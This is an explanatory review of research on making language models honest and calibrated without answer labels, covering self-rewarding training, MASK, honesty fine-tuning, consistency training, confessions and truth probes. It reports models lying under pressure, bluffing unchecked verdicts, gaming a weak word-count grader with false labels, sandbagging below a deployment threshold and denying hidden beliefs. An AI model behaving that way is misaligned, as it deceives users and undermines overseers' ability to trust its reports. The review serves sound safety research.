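Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question for the majority vote and trained on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, and its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%. Its accuracy on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Some of the gain probably comes from better formatting. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 but 36.3% of the medium ones, so lack of ability can't explain most of its failures on the easy ones. Training raised its score on the easiest problems to 71.2% and shortened its responses to them from about 2,300 tokens to 600.

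On AIME 2024, the 7B model's majority answer was initially right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues explain that when wrong answers are scattered, most differ from the wrong majority answer and so correctly receive no reward. But if 17 of 100 samples give the wrong majority answer, 5 give the right answer and 78 give other wrong answers, training reinforces only the wrong majority answer, even though 78% of the rewards are correct.

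Training on such a question can only help on other questions, and sometimes it does. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 problems chosen so that nearly every majority answer was wrong. The model's answers to those problems became more consistent but not correct, while its accuracy on two other maths tests improved. In a related test with an entropy reward, they trained on 25 problems one at a time. The model's answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems, and on the other 22 it became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

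Yang, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with different amounts of labelled data. In mathematics, majority-vote training without labels reached 42.7% accuracy, against 46.7% with full labels. Another method reached 47.9% with labels for only 10% of the questions. It kept a self-labelled question only if the model's internal activations resembled those for verified answers. In a loan-credit task with 500 labelled examples, adding 1,000 examples labelled by majority vote made accuracy about 3% worse than using the labelled examples alone, while filtering the added examples in the same way made it 14% better. Neither these comparisons nor Zuo and colleagues' main results measured honesty.

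### Collapse in long runs

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the method for longer on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On two training sets, it matched the peak accuracy of training with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the final accuracy of training with correct answers, and then collapsed. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, which earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree.

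Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. A developer can stop training at the peak, which the researchers located with labels for 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems. A developer can also have the original model supply all the majority answers before training starts, so that later changes in the model can't affect them. Training on only the one-third of problems with the strongest majorities also held off the collapse for three passes through the data.

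He and colleagues tried to tune the problem away on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and even their most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The five rewards they compared failed in different ways:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short responses, because each extra token lowers the product.
- Rewarding low entropy produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.
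- Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly.

Over 600 steps, training collapsed in runs on 512 or more problems but stayed stable in runs on 32 or 128. This may be why studies that train on a small set of problems, such as the 30 in AIME 2024, report no collapse.

Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual questions. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked each MATH-500 problem through training. For Llama-3.2-3B, it classed 53.8% of problems as degraded and 0.2% as newly learned, although the usual accuracy score did not show this. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 0.8% and 0.4%, so the harm depends heavily on the model.

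### What happens to calibration

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, measured confidence as well as accuracy. They tested models released with *Co-rewarding*, which had learned from about 14,000 maths problems. These are the results for Qwen3-8B-Base, with the AIME columns averaged over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 competitions:

| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 confidence | MATH-500 calibration error | AIME accuracy | AIME confidence | AIME calibration error |
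|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.6% | 0.91 | 0.31 | 11.1% | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Majority answer | 78.2% | 0.96 | 0.18 | 8.6% | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Low entropy | 79.0% | 0.97 | 0.18 | 12.5% | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Self-certainty | 83.2% | 0.96 | 0.13 | 16.5% | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Every reward made the model more confident on both tests. On MATH-500, the calibration error still fell because accuracy rose more than confidence. On the AIME problems, majority-vote training made the model less accurate but more confident, as in the 60–40 example with a wrong majority. Confidence here is the average token probability, which was already above 0.9 before training, so the table can't show whether vote shares move from 0.6 to 1.

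Zhang, Peng and colleagues address this by using the vote for two separate rewards. The model still earns a reward when its answer matches the majority. It also states a confidence c and receives a reward of −(c − q)², where q is the share of samples that gave the same answer. A wrong answer with 60% of the votes then has a confidence target of 0.6 instead of 1.

The target q has to stay nearly fixed while the model changes. When they computed q from the current model on AIME 2024, the samples for some questions converged on a wrong answer, and the model's stated confidence rose towards 1 along with q. They therefore store the original model's vote shares and, after each pass through the data, move them only 1% of the way towards the current model's.

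On Natural Questions, training with the vote share as the confidence target cut Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.873 to 0.190 and raised its AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752. Using the majority verdict as the target instead left the error at 0.751. This is direct evidence that training can make honesty better calibrated without correctness labels, and the confidence appears in the model's own text. But Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested on the same questions they trained on, and if all the original samples shared a misconception, its confidence target would still be near 1.

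Their mathematical guarantee does not help with such errors. It limits the difference between their confidence objective and the ideal one to 2ε, where ε is the average gap between an answer's vote share and its chance of being right. On the 60–40 question with a wrong majority, ε is 0.6, so the limit is 1.2. This limit has no effect because the two objectives can never differ by more than 1.

### Rewards from an external checker

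An external checker, such as a program that compares answers with a key or runs code against tests, can reward the right answer even when most samples are wrong. On the 60–40 question, it rewards the 40% of samples that are right, and if each round doubles the odds of the right answer, accuracy goes from 0.40 to 0.57, 0.73 and 0.84. The checker also grades a given answer the same way as the model changes, so the model can't increase its reward just by agreeing with itself. If every sample is wrong, however, none is rewarded and the model learns nothing from the question.

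Checking answers can also correct a wrong majority vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes each round, and it uses a tool to check answers before the vote decides the reward.

A model can be poorly calibrated even when it is trained on correct rewards. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that scoring whole responses as right or wrong leads to overconfidence because of how the reward is structured. The expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on responses that succeed, and the reward has no term for how sure the model should be.

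A reward that gives abstaining no credit also favours guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. The model abstains in four of eight samples and guesses in the other four, getting one right. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each sample with the group's average, here 1/8. The right guess scores +0.875, and the three wrong guesses and four abstentions score −0.125 each. Guesses average +0.125, so training makes guessing more common and abstaining rarer, even though three of the four guesses were wrong.

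"I don't know" also could never win the majority vote in Shafayat and colleagues' method, because they count only samples that contain a final answer.

### When a reward teaches bluffing

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study rewards based on checks that can confirm one claim but not its opposite. In their coding task, a model says whether a short Python function is correct. If it says the function has a bug, it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure. No test can prove that a function is correct, so the model always gets the reward for calling a function correct, even when it has a bug.

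Let b be the payment for the unchecked verdict, r the payment for a confirmed bug and p the chance that the model's proposed input works. On a buggy function, the bluff earns b and an honest attempt earns pr on average, so honesty should survive when

pr ÷ b > 1

One of their models had p = 0.735, so a confirmed bug must pay at least 1.36 times as much as the unchecked verdict.

They tested this rule on three tasks with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The first was the Python task. The second was a logic task in Datalog, a simple rule language, where the model says whether a statement follows from given facts. The reward deliberately gives credit for an unproved "yes", while a "no" needs a checkable list of everything that does follow. The third was grade-school maths, where the model could abstain. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in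 collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant items.

In the maths task, "I don't know" earns the guaranteed reward, so the opposite failure occurs and the model can abstain too often. The model was right 70% of the time when it answered, so by the rule the penalty for a wrong answer should be at most 2.3 times the reward for a right one. With a penalty of about 3 it kept answering, but with a penalty of about 9 it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. Rewarding abstention can therefore stop the model from guessing or lead it to claim ignorance falsely, depending on the size of the penalty.

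Below the threshold, the outcome depends on whether honest attempts improve before bluffs crowd them out. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier Datalog task, all four runs became much less honest, then recovered to 68–85% honesty. To test whether improvement caused the recovery, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. All nine lottery runs below the threshold collapsed. Of the nine matched runs with a checker, five ended at least 60% honest, two collapsed and two ended in between.

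The simple rule leaves out the functions that really are correct. Training on them teaches the model to say "correct", and this carries over to buggy ones. The fuller condition for a single training step is

p̃r ÷ b > 1 + κ

where κ measures this pull and p̃ is the success rate on items where the model still gives both verdicts. κ shrinks as the model settles on the functions that are correct, so a run just above the threshold can start by bluffing more and recover later. Paying too much for bugs causes the reverse problem. At a ratio of 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct functions correct after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74%.

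They propose giving a large reward for checked claims until the model's success rate has risen, and cutting the reward only once the new rate keeps the ratio above 1. On the harder Datalog task, a first phase that rewarded only valid proofs and lists raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. After the reward was cut, the model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. Without the first phase, the same rewards lowered its honesty to 4–15%, and it ended at 20–47%. Most of the other results near the threshold come from one or two runs each.

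In these figures, a model counts as honest if it gives the right verdict, so it could fail through ignorance. To look for insincerity, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to one Datalog model's activations before training and applied it to the ten collapsed versions. The probe still ranked statements that follow from the facts above those that don't, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, so the models had kept the distinction even though their answers no longer expressed it. But at its original cut-off, the probe classified as true 55% to 98% of the statements to which the models wrongly answered "yes". The models' internal signal had moved in the same direction as their answers, which makes it harder to say that they were asserting what they believed to be false.

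## Training models not to say what they believe is false

Bottman and Oblomkov could not determine whether their collapsed models were lying, because the internal signal they treated as belief had changed along with the answers. Most research on sincerity uses a simpler test, asking a model about the same fact with and without a reason to lie and comparing the answers. This test needs no correctness labels, but someone has to write the situations that give the model a reason to lie.

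### Asking with and without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test of 1,500 examples on this comparison. Each example concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and has a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The prompt might ask for a press statement or a grant proposal that would read better with a false claim. The test has four steps:

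1. Give the model the pressure prompt and record its response.
2. Ask about the proposition neutrally three times. If it is a yes-or-no matter, ask two indirect questions as well.
3. Have another language model read each response and note which answer it commits to, if any.
4. Compare the answers with a program.

Ren and colleagues count the model as lying if its neutral answers agree with one another and its answer under pressure contradicts them. They don't count evasive responses as lies, or cases where the neutral answers are inconsistent. They use the answer key only to measure accuracy, by checking whether the neutral answers are true.

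Ren and colleagues list lie rates for ten prominent models, ranging from 27% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for xAI's Grok 2, with OpenAI's GPT-4o at 45%. None of the leading models openly told the truth in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have been evasive, or had no consistent belief, in more than a quarter of them. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, the test's automatic verdicts matched theirs 86% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its role after each response and asked whether it had lied. Its replies agreed with the test in 84% of the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly told the truth.

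Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest. Computing power had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score, which is one minus the lie rate.

The scoring may explain part of that negative correlation. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs about 50 of 100 propositions, a larger model has them about 90, and each lies on half of those. Their lie rates are 25% and 45%, although the larger model is no more willing to lie. Ren and colleagues found that larger models had consistent beliefs more often. They calculate some lie rates without the cases that lack a consistent belief, but the score they compare with computing power includes those cases. The models also came from five families whose assistants were trained differently, and Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty mainly to design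 choices and fine-tuning.

All these models are from early 2025 or earlier. Developers have published MASK scores for only a few of the frontier models released since then, according to the newsletter post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*. The lie rates are therefore out of date, and it is unclear whether larger models are still no more honest than smaller ones.

MASK took a lot of human work to build, even though its verdicts require no answer key. Ren and colleagues first tried generating the pressure prompts automatically, but they were poor and too similar, so people wrote all of them. The writers had to pass a quiz, reviewers sent back work that didn't meet the requirements, and auditors checked a tenth of the finished examples. Models then produced the propositions, neutral questions and reference answers from the prompts.

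Ren and colleagues also tried two simple remedies on old Llama 2 models. An added instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 9% for the 13-billion one. The other remedy trained low-rank adapters to shift the model's activations towards

target = current activation + α × (activation with an honest instruction − activation with a dishonest one)

where α sets the size of the shift. This raised the scores by 7% and 13%. It uses no correctness labels, since the only outside information about honesty is in the two instructions.

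### Fine-tuning on honest responses

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers compared ways of making dishonest models honest. They used 32 "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of that month's papers. Fine-tuning the models on general examples of honesty, unrelated to the test situations, worked best. It raised honesty from 27% to 65% across five kinds of test, according to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the study. About a third of the responses still fell short after training. The models were dishonest by design, so the 27% is not an estimate for commercial assistants.

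The training data came in two main formats. In the first, a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) encourages the model to deceive, but the target response is honest. For instance, the system prompt might tell a shop assistant to hide a product's defect, and the target response would disclose it. In examples like this, the prompt contains the fact the model should disclose, so whoever writes the target response needs no other source for the correct answer. In the second format, the model has already deceived the user, and the target response honestly admits this when the user asks about it.

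In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used both formats on models that had not been made dishonest for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about these topics but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge and training suppresses it.

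The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 censored topics and selected the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using 90 of them for the final test. To get reference facts without a human answer key, they collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored OpenAI model. They kept the more than 1,500 facts that appeared in at least three answers and that a Google model confirmed.

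After honesty fine-tuning, the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 73% of these facts, up from 26%. A fact counts as revealed if, out of ten answers to the same question, more mention it than contradict it, so one mention is enough if the other nine answers leave it out. The 73% therefore better reflects what a persistent questioner could learn from the model than how honest a single answer is. Honesty fine-tuning brought out far more facts than any other method tested on this model. No method eliminated false answers from either model.

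The facts must have come from the model itself, because none of the training data was about the censored topics. Casademunt and colleagues generated some of the data with Western models, but data from the censored models generally worked better.

It is less clear that the honesty examples caused the improvement. Training on Alpaca, here a set of ordinary chat exchanges, also made the answers more truthful, though less than the honesty data did. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may simply undo some of the censorship training. Training on the same chat questions with responses from DeepSeek, another Chinese model family, made the answers less truthful.

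*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports a negative result that supports this suspicion. Its experiments trained a model on reasoning that ended in either a true or a false answer to questions such as whether an author was male or female. They then tested the model on unrelated material, including MASK and the questions from Casademunt and colleagues. Training changed the model's behaviour by the same amount and in the same direction whether the answers were true or false. Experiments on honesty training therefore need a control that trains on similar text that doesn't demonstrate honesty.

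MASK's procedure would not count this censorship as lying. The model gives the false answer even when asked a neutral question about Tiananmen, so the test would record that answer as the model's belief. If the model occasionally told the truth when asked again, the test would record no consistent belief. Casademunt and colleagues infer insincerity from the model's ability to state the facts under other conditions. This is a looser standard, since the knowledge may not be active when the model gives the false answer.

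People can fine-tune a model on honesty without labeling facts about the subject it lies about, but they have to decide what an honest response to a deceptive instruction looks like and check that the examples match. Anthropic's researchers later found that one of the honesty data files they had released contained only dishonest responses, although they believe their own experiments used the right data.

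Models might do some of this checking. When Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored models their own responses as if another model had written them, the models detected false ones almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. The researchers suggest that good lie detectors could remove the need for reference facts in honesty training. SOLiD similarly uses a probe to decide which responses experts review.

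### Training the slanted answer to match the neutral one

A model's neutral answer can also be a training target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied this idea to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, paired each multiple-choice question with a slanted version in which the user says they prefer a particular wrong option. The model answers the neutral version before training starts, and training then minimizes

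loss = −log Pr(neutral answer given slanted prompt)

This version of the method, which earlier researchers had introduced, works on the model's text. Irpan and colleagues also tried a version that works on activations:

loss = average of (activation on slanted prompt − original activation on neutral prompt)²

The average covers every layer and the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Training on all token positions had made the model behave erratically.

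They trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions from three collections and tested them on MMLU questions with a wrong suggestion added. Training on text and training on activations reduced sycophancy by about the same amount. Gemma 2 2B resisted the suggestion 49% of the time before training and 64% after training on activations. Copying the neutral prompt's activations into the model while it processed the slanted prompt raised this to 86%, so the training achieved only part of the possible improvement. Training on text did not lower accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions, and it raised accuracy slightly for the two 27-billion-parameter models.

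Fresh answers from the model worked better than older answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model. With the older data, all five models were less accurate, and all but the smallest were more sycophantic. Self-generated labels have an advantage here because they improve along with the model.

The method can make a model only as accurate as its neutral answers. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right when asked neutrally and 50 when the user suggests a wrong option. Perfect consistency would bring it back to 70. The 30 wrong neutral answers would also be training targets, so the model would learn to keep giving them when a user disagrees. Irpan and colleagues point out that their method, unlike an earlier one, enforces consistency even on questions the model gets wrong. A model that censors a topic when asked neutrally would likewise learn to censor it consistently.

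A user's opinion can be evidence that a model should weigh, but the model has no reason to learn this from training data in which the user always prefers a wrong answer. One of the paper's sample prompts attributes the wrong answer to a maths expert, whose view would normally deserve some weight. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the models might learn to ignore too much, and their checks for this were limited.

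A common way to score sycophancy has the same blind spot. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which compares four such methods on five models, uses

bias = Pr(suggested answer given slanted prompt) − Pr(suggested answer given neutral prompt)

If a model picks a wrong option 45% of the time when the user favours it and 15% of the time otherwise, its bias is 30 percentage points. Subtracting the 15% isolates the effect of the user's suggestion, but it also means that a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a bias of zero.

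The training targets need no human labels, but people still choose the questions and design the slanted prompts. Irpan and colleagues also needed an answer key to write theirs, because the user had to prefer a wrong option. A developer without a key could have the user prefer any option other than the model's neutral answer. In separate experiments on harmful requests, the researchers filtered the data so that training would not make bad behaviour consistent. Filtering out wrong neutral answers in the same way would require correctness labels.

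### Rewarding an honest account afterwards

In December 2025, OpenAI introduced an approach that trains a model to be honest in a second output, called a confession, and leaves the main answer unchanged. After finishing a task, the model writes a confession in which it lists what a good answer should have done, judges whether its answer did so, and notes any uncertainties. A grading model rewards the confession only for its honesty.

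*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn this reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, reinforcement learning favours fooling them. Admitting this afterwards is much easier than solving the task, because the model can point to the trick it used and the grader only has to check that one claim. Honesty is the better strategy whenever the grader is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial.

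The model also has to keep the reward from the original task, or it would have a reason to hide what it did. Suppose a model has cheated and earned 1 point, and the grader awards another point for 90% of true admissions and 50% of false denials:

| What the model does | Task reward | Average confession reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies cheating | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Admits it and keeps the task reward | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
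| Admits it and loses the task reward | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

OpenAI tested the argument on a task where each sentence had to contain a set number of words, using a weak grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have twelve words, and the grader became worse at noticing failures as training went on. The same weak model graded the confessions, yet they became more accurate throughout training and ended near 100%. In one example, the model labeled its sentences with false word counts, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

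Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training on several tests of bad behaviour that the training had not covered. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to admit that this behaviour had made it fail an objective, and less likely to say it was unsure. When it had behaved well, training made little difference because most of its confessions were already correct.

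Results were worse on a sandbagging test in which the model was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, the model more often failed to confess fully. In most of these cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

Confessions also fail more often when the model is confused about the task than when it misbehaves on purpose. A model that wrongly believes it has followed the instructions will report that it has, so confessions can help make a model sincere but do little about its confident errors. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer the questions in the confession form honestly without revealing a problem that none of them cover.

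The grader doesn't need correctness labels, so OpenAI can add confessions to all its reinforcement learning, not just to special safety exercises. But the grader must be given the task's requirements and be able to verify what the model confesses. If the grader and the model share a misconception, the grader will reward a mistaken claim of success. People still have to design the confession form and the grading instructions, and define what counts as bad behaviour on each test.

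Like EliCal's confidence score, a confession accompanies an answer that may be no more honest than before, so someone who reads only the answer may still be misled. Barak and colleagues say that confessions report misbehaviour without preventing it. In many of OpenAI's tests, a monitoring model also did worse with the confession than with the answering model's step-by-step reasoning, although many of those tests looked for the influence of a hint or a bias, which confessions are not designed to reveal.

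### Letting AI agents design the training

Anthropic has used AI agents to search for honesty training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on mitigating ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time. One was deception, which they define as a model stating, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false. They treat concealing uncertainty, a failure of calibrated honesty, as a separate problem.

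Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score before trying again. For deception, the agents trained Google's Gemma-2-2B, and the score came from three parts of MASK. On each part, Chen and colleagues measured how far training raised the model from its original score toward a perfect score, as a fraction of the gap between the two.

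They combined the three results with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps would score 43%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 63%. The agents could not use test questions or train on responses from a stronger model.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the deception gap on average across several runs. Six experienced safety researchers working under the same rules proposed methods that closed 20% on average. The agents' methods for reducing deception also beat the untrained model on DeceptionBench, a test the agents never saw, and worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

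The comparison with people is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, whereas the agents made more than 150 attempts at the deception task in one run. Reporting the best of so many attempts also favours the agents, since some scores will be high by luck. The 20% is an average over the human ideas, and at least one of them must have been far better than that, because Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one.

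The more honest model may also be less useful. Across the ten problems, the best methods lowered scores on an instruction-following test, and for five of the problems, including deception, the drop was 9.5 to 12 percentage points. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's abilities, but with 200 test prompts, their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. MASK's usual honesty score also gives full credit for evasive responses, so a model can improve its score without telling the truth more often.

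Almost all the agents' methods built their training targets from the small model's own outputs and simple rules, so training used few human labels. The score relied more on human judgment, because the agents chose among their methods by how well each did on MASK's handwritten prompts. People also selected the benchmarks and read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each before accepting it. The search would be hard to repeat for a kind of dishonesty that has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues also found that methods agents had tuned on a single benchmark did not generalize, and all three parts of the deception score came from MASK.

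In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 worked on all ten problems at once, because fixing one can make another worse. Chen and colleagues mention evidence that consistency training can strengthen a model's existing bad tendencies. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version closed 65% of the gap on automated behaviour tests, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Those figures cover all ten problems, so they don't show how much more honest the model became.

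### Whether the test models believe otherwise

Experiments on models trained to lie assume that the models still know the truth. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that the main obstacle to detecting deception is the lack of examples in which a model is definitely being deceptive or definitely being honest. Training faces the same obstacle, since researchers cannot tell whether a method has stopped a model from lying unless they know it was lying before.

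*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model fine-tuned to say the sky is green. The model might still believe the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It might instead have come to believe the sky is green, or have learned the sentence as a reflex, without any sense that it is false. The researchers, at the UK's AI Security Institute, examined seven families of publicly available model organisms and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. In a forum post of the same name, they explain that the models' creators had usually checked only that the behaviour occurred. Most had built the models to test auditing methods, for which the behaviour was enough.

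The definition of lying also matters here. Cooney and colleagues count a model as lying only if it knows, in the situation where it makes a statement, that the statement is false. By their account, Anthropic's November 2025 study counted a model as lying if it held the contrary belief in any situation. Under the looser definition, a rise in honesty from 27% to 65% could partly mean that training replaced reflexive false answers with knowledge the model already showed in other situations. That is still useful, but it is weaker evidence that the same training would work on a model that knows it is lying and has a reason to continue.

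Prompts can create a similar doubt. Cooney and colleagues note that a model may sincerely adopt a role's beliefs while playing it. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this in MASK by leaving out prompts that were obviously fictional or claimed to present new evidence, since either kind might change what the model believes.

To get clearer cases, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. They wrote instructions describing each secret behaviour, had one AI model generate about 2,000 questions and another edit the responses, and then fine-tuned each model on the questions and edited responses without the instructions. One model believes that every user is female. Asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and uses the feminine form "allée". When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it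 reasons that it does but should deny it, and then denies it. The belief also affects tasks the model was not trained on, which would not happen if it had only memorized a denial.

Lie detectors that worked on prompted lies did much worse on these models. For the three detectors that do not read the model's reasoning, median balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates for lies and for honest answers) fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. A detector model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose reasoning reveals that they are lying.

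Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is hard to avoid. Proving that a model secretly believes something is a kind of lie detection, so researchers can verify only the lies they already have some way to detect. A model that also kept its belief out of its reasoning would not have qualified for the study. They tested detectors on their 13 models, but not honesty training, so it remains unknown whether fine-tuning on honest responses or rewarding confessions would make these models stop lying.

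## Stress tests on misleading, unbalanced and unanswerable data

Cooney and colleagues' lie detectors did well on familiar kinds of lies but much worse on new ones. Methods for finding true statements without labels may have the same weakness, because researchers usually test them on tidy data. In the version of GSM8K that most of these studies use, about half of the maths solutions are right, every solution is clearly right or wrong, and no other feature of the solutions stands out more than correctness.

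Developers would want to use these methods on messier data. A log of commands that AI agents have run will contain few malicious ones, if any. Political claims differ in which side they favour as well as in whether they are true, and there are some research questions the model can't answer. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a range of methods on datasets with each of these problems, and none was reliable on all of them.

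### A character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues gave the first demonstration in 2023. They proved that contrast-consistent search can follow any feature, and they also tested which feature it follows in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added a line to each review giving the randomly chosen opinion of a character named Alice. Probes trained without labels identified the reviewer's sentiment well on the original reviews, but identified Alice's opinion instead once the line was added.

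When Farquhar and colleagues ended each prompt with an irrelevant word, either "Banana" or "Shed", the probes' accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many probes separated the two words perfectly instead. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well in all the experiments, so the model's activations contained the right answer.

The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, which made her opinion hard to ignore. In a subtler test, Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The contrast-consistent probes differed only in their random starting values, but almost half of them predicted her wrong answers. Other label-free methods were mostly accurate on this test. Farquhar and colleagues predicted that better methods would avoid distractions like "Banana" but would still fail to distinguish a model's knowledge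 from the beliefs of a character it can simulate.

### Prompts, probes and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tested this prediction on more methods and more realistic data. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which judged each claim without writing out reasoning.

The prompting methods prompt the model to judge whether a claim is true and use the difference between the log-probabilities of "True" and "False" as a truth score. One version includes no examples, one includes examples with random labels, and one, called bootstrapping, includes examples the model labeled earlier.

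The probing methods read the model's activations on each claim with "True" and with "False" added, after subtracting each group's average as in contrast-consistent search. A probe is a list of weights w, one for each number in the activation, and its truth score is

score = w · (activation with "True" − activation with "False")

Contrast-consistent search finds the w that minimizes its consistency and confidence losses, while principal component analysis (PCA) sets w to the direction in which the differences between the two activations vary most.

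PCA can pick a distracting feature over truth if that feature varies more. Suppose a right solution moves the difference by +1 in one direction and a wrong solution moves it by −1. In another direction, a professor's agreement moves it by +2 and disagreement by −2. The variance is 1 in the truth direction and 4 in the professor direction, so PCA picks the professor direction. If the professor is right half the time, the probe is no better than guessing, even though the truth direction separates the solutions perfectly.

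Canavan and colleagues also tested easy-to-hard training, in which a probe learns from labelled examples of an easy task and is then applied to a hard one. Their easy examples were statements that one number is larger than another. A short program can label these, so the correctness labels require almost no human work. Adding other easy datasets made little difference in early trials.

The label-free methods also benefited from labels. Canavan and colleagues used activations from the layer where contrast-consistent search worked best on ordinary GSM8K, and they chose which end of each label-free probe meant "true" by which gave the higher AUROC. A probe that would have scored 0.3 therefore scored 0.7, so the results for these probes are somewhat better than a developer without labels could expect.

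### When something stands out more than truth

For the maths test, Canavan and colleagues showed the 8-billion-parameter model two solutions to each GSM8K problem, one right and one wrong, and asked it to judge whether the first was more correct. They then added one of three distractions to a randomly chosen solution:

| Distraction | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor's answer agrees with the solution | a drop of more than 10 percentage points |
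| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | within 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | within 2 points |

These figures apply to most of the methods. The order is consistent with the idea that a distraction does more harm when the model can pick it out more easily.

The professor test is a little unfair, because a professor's answer is normally good evidence, and a model that cannot solve the problem would be sensible to defer to it. Still, the test shows that a method can follow the professor's answer even when it is worthless as evidence. Someone who sees only the labels could not tell that this had happened.

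The political test used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, and needed no added distraction. Canavan and colleagues used labels for both factual correctness and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's predictions correctly followed political leaning. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the predictions of every method except the PCA ensembles still followed leaning more closely than correctness.

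This failure may be partly due to ignorance, since PolitiFact's verdicts can depend on details that a small model doesn't know, while a claim's political leaning is easier to recognise from its wording. Either way, a model trained for honesty on these labels would learn to call claims true or false according to their politics, even when it knew whether they were true.

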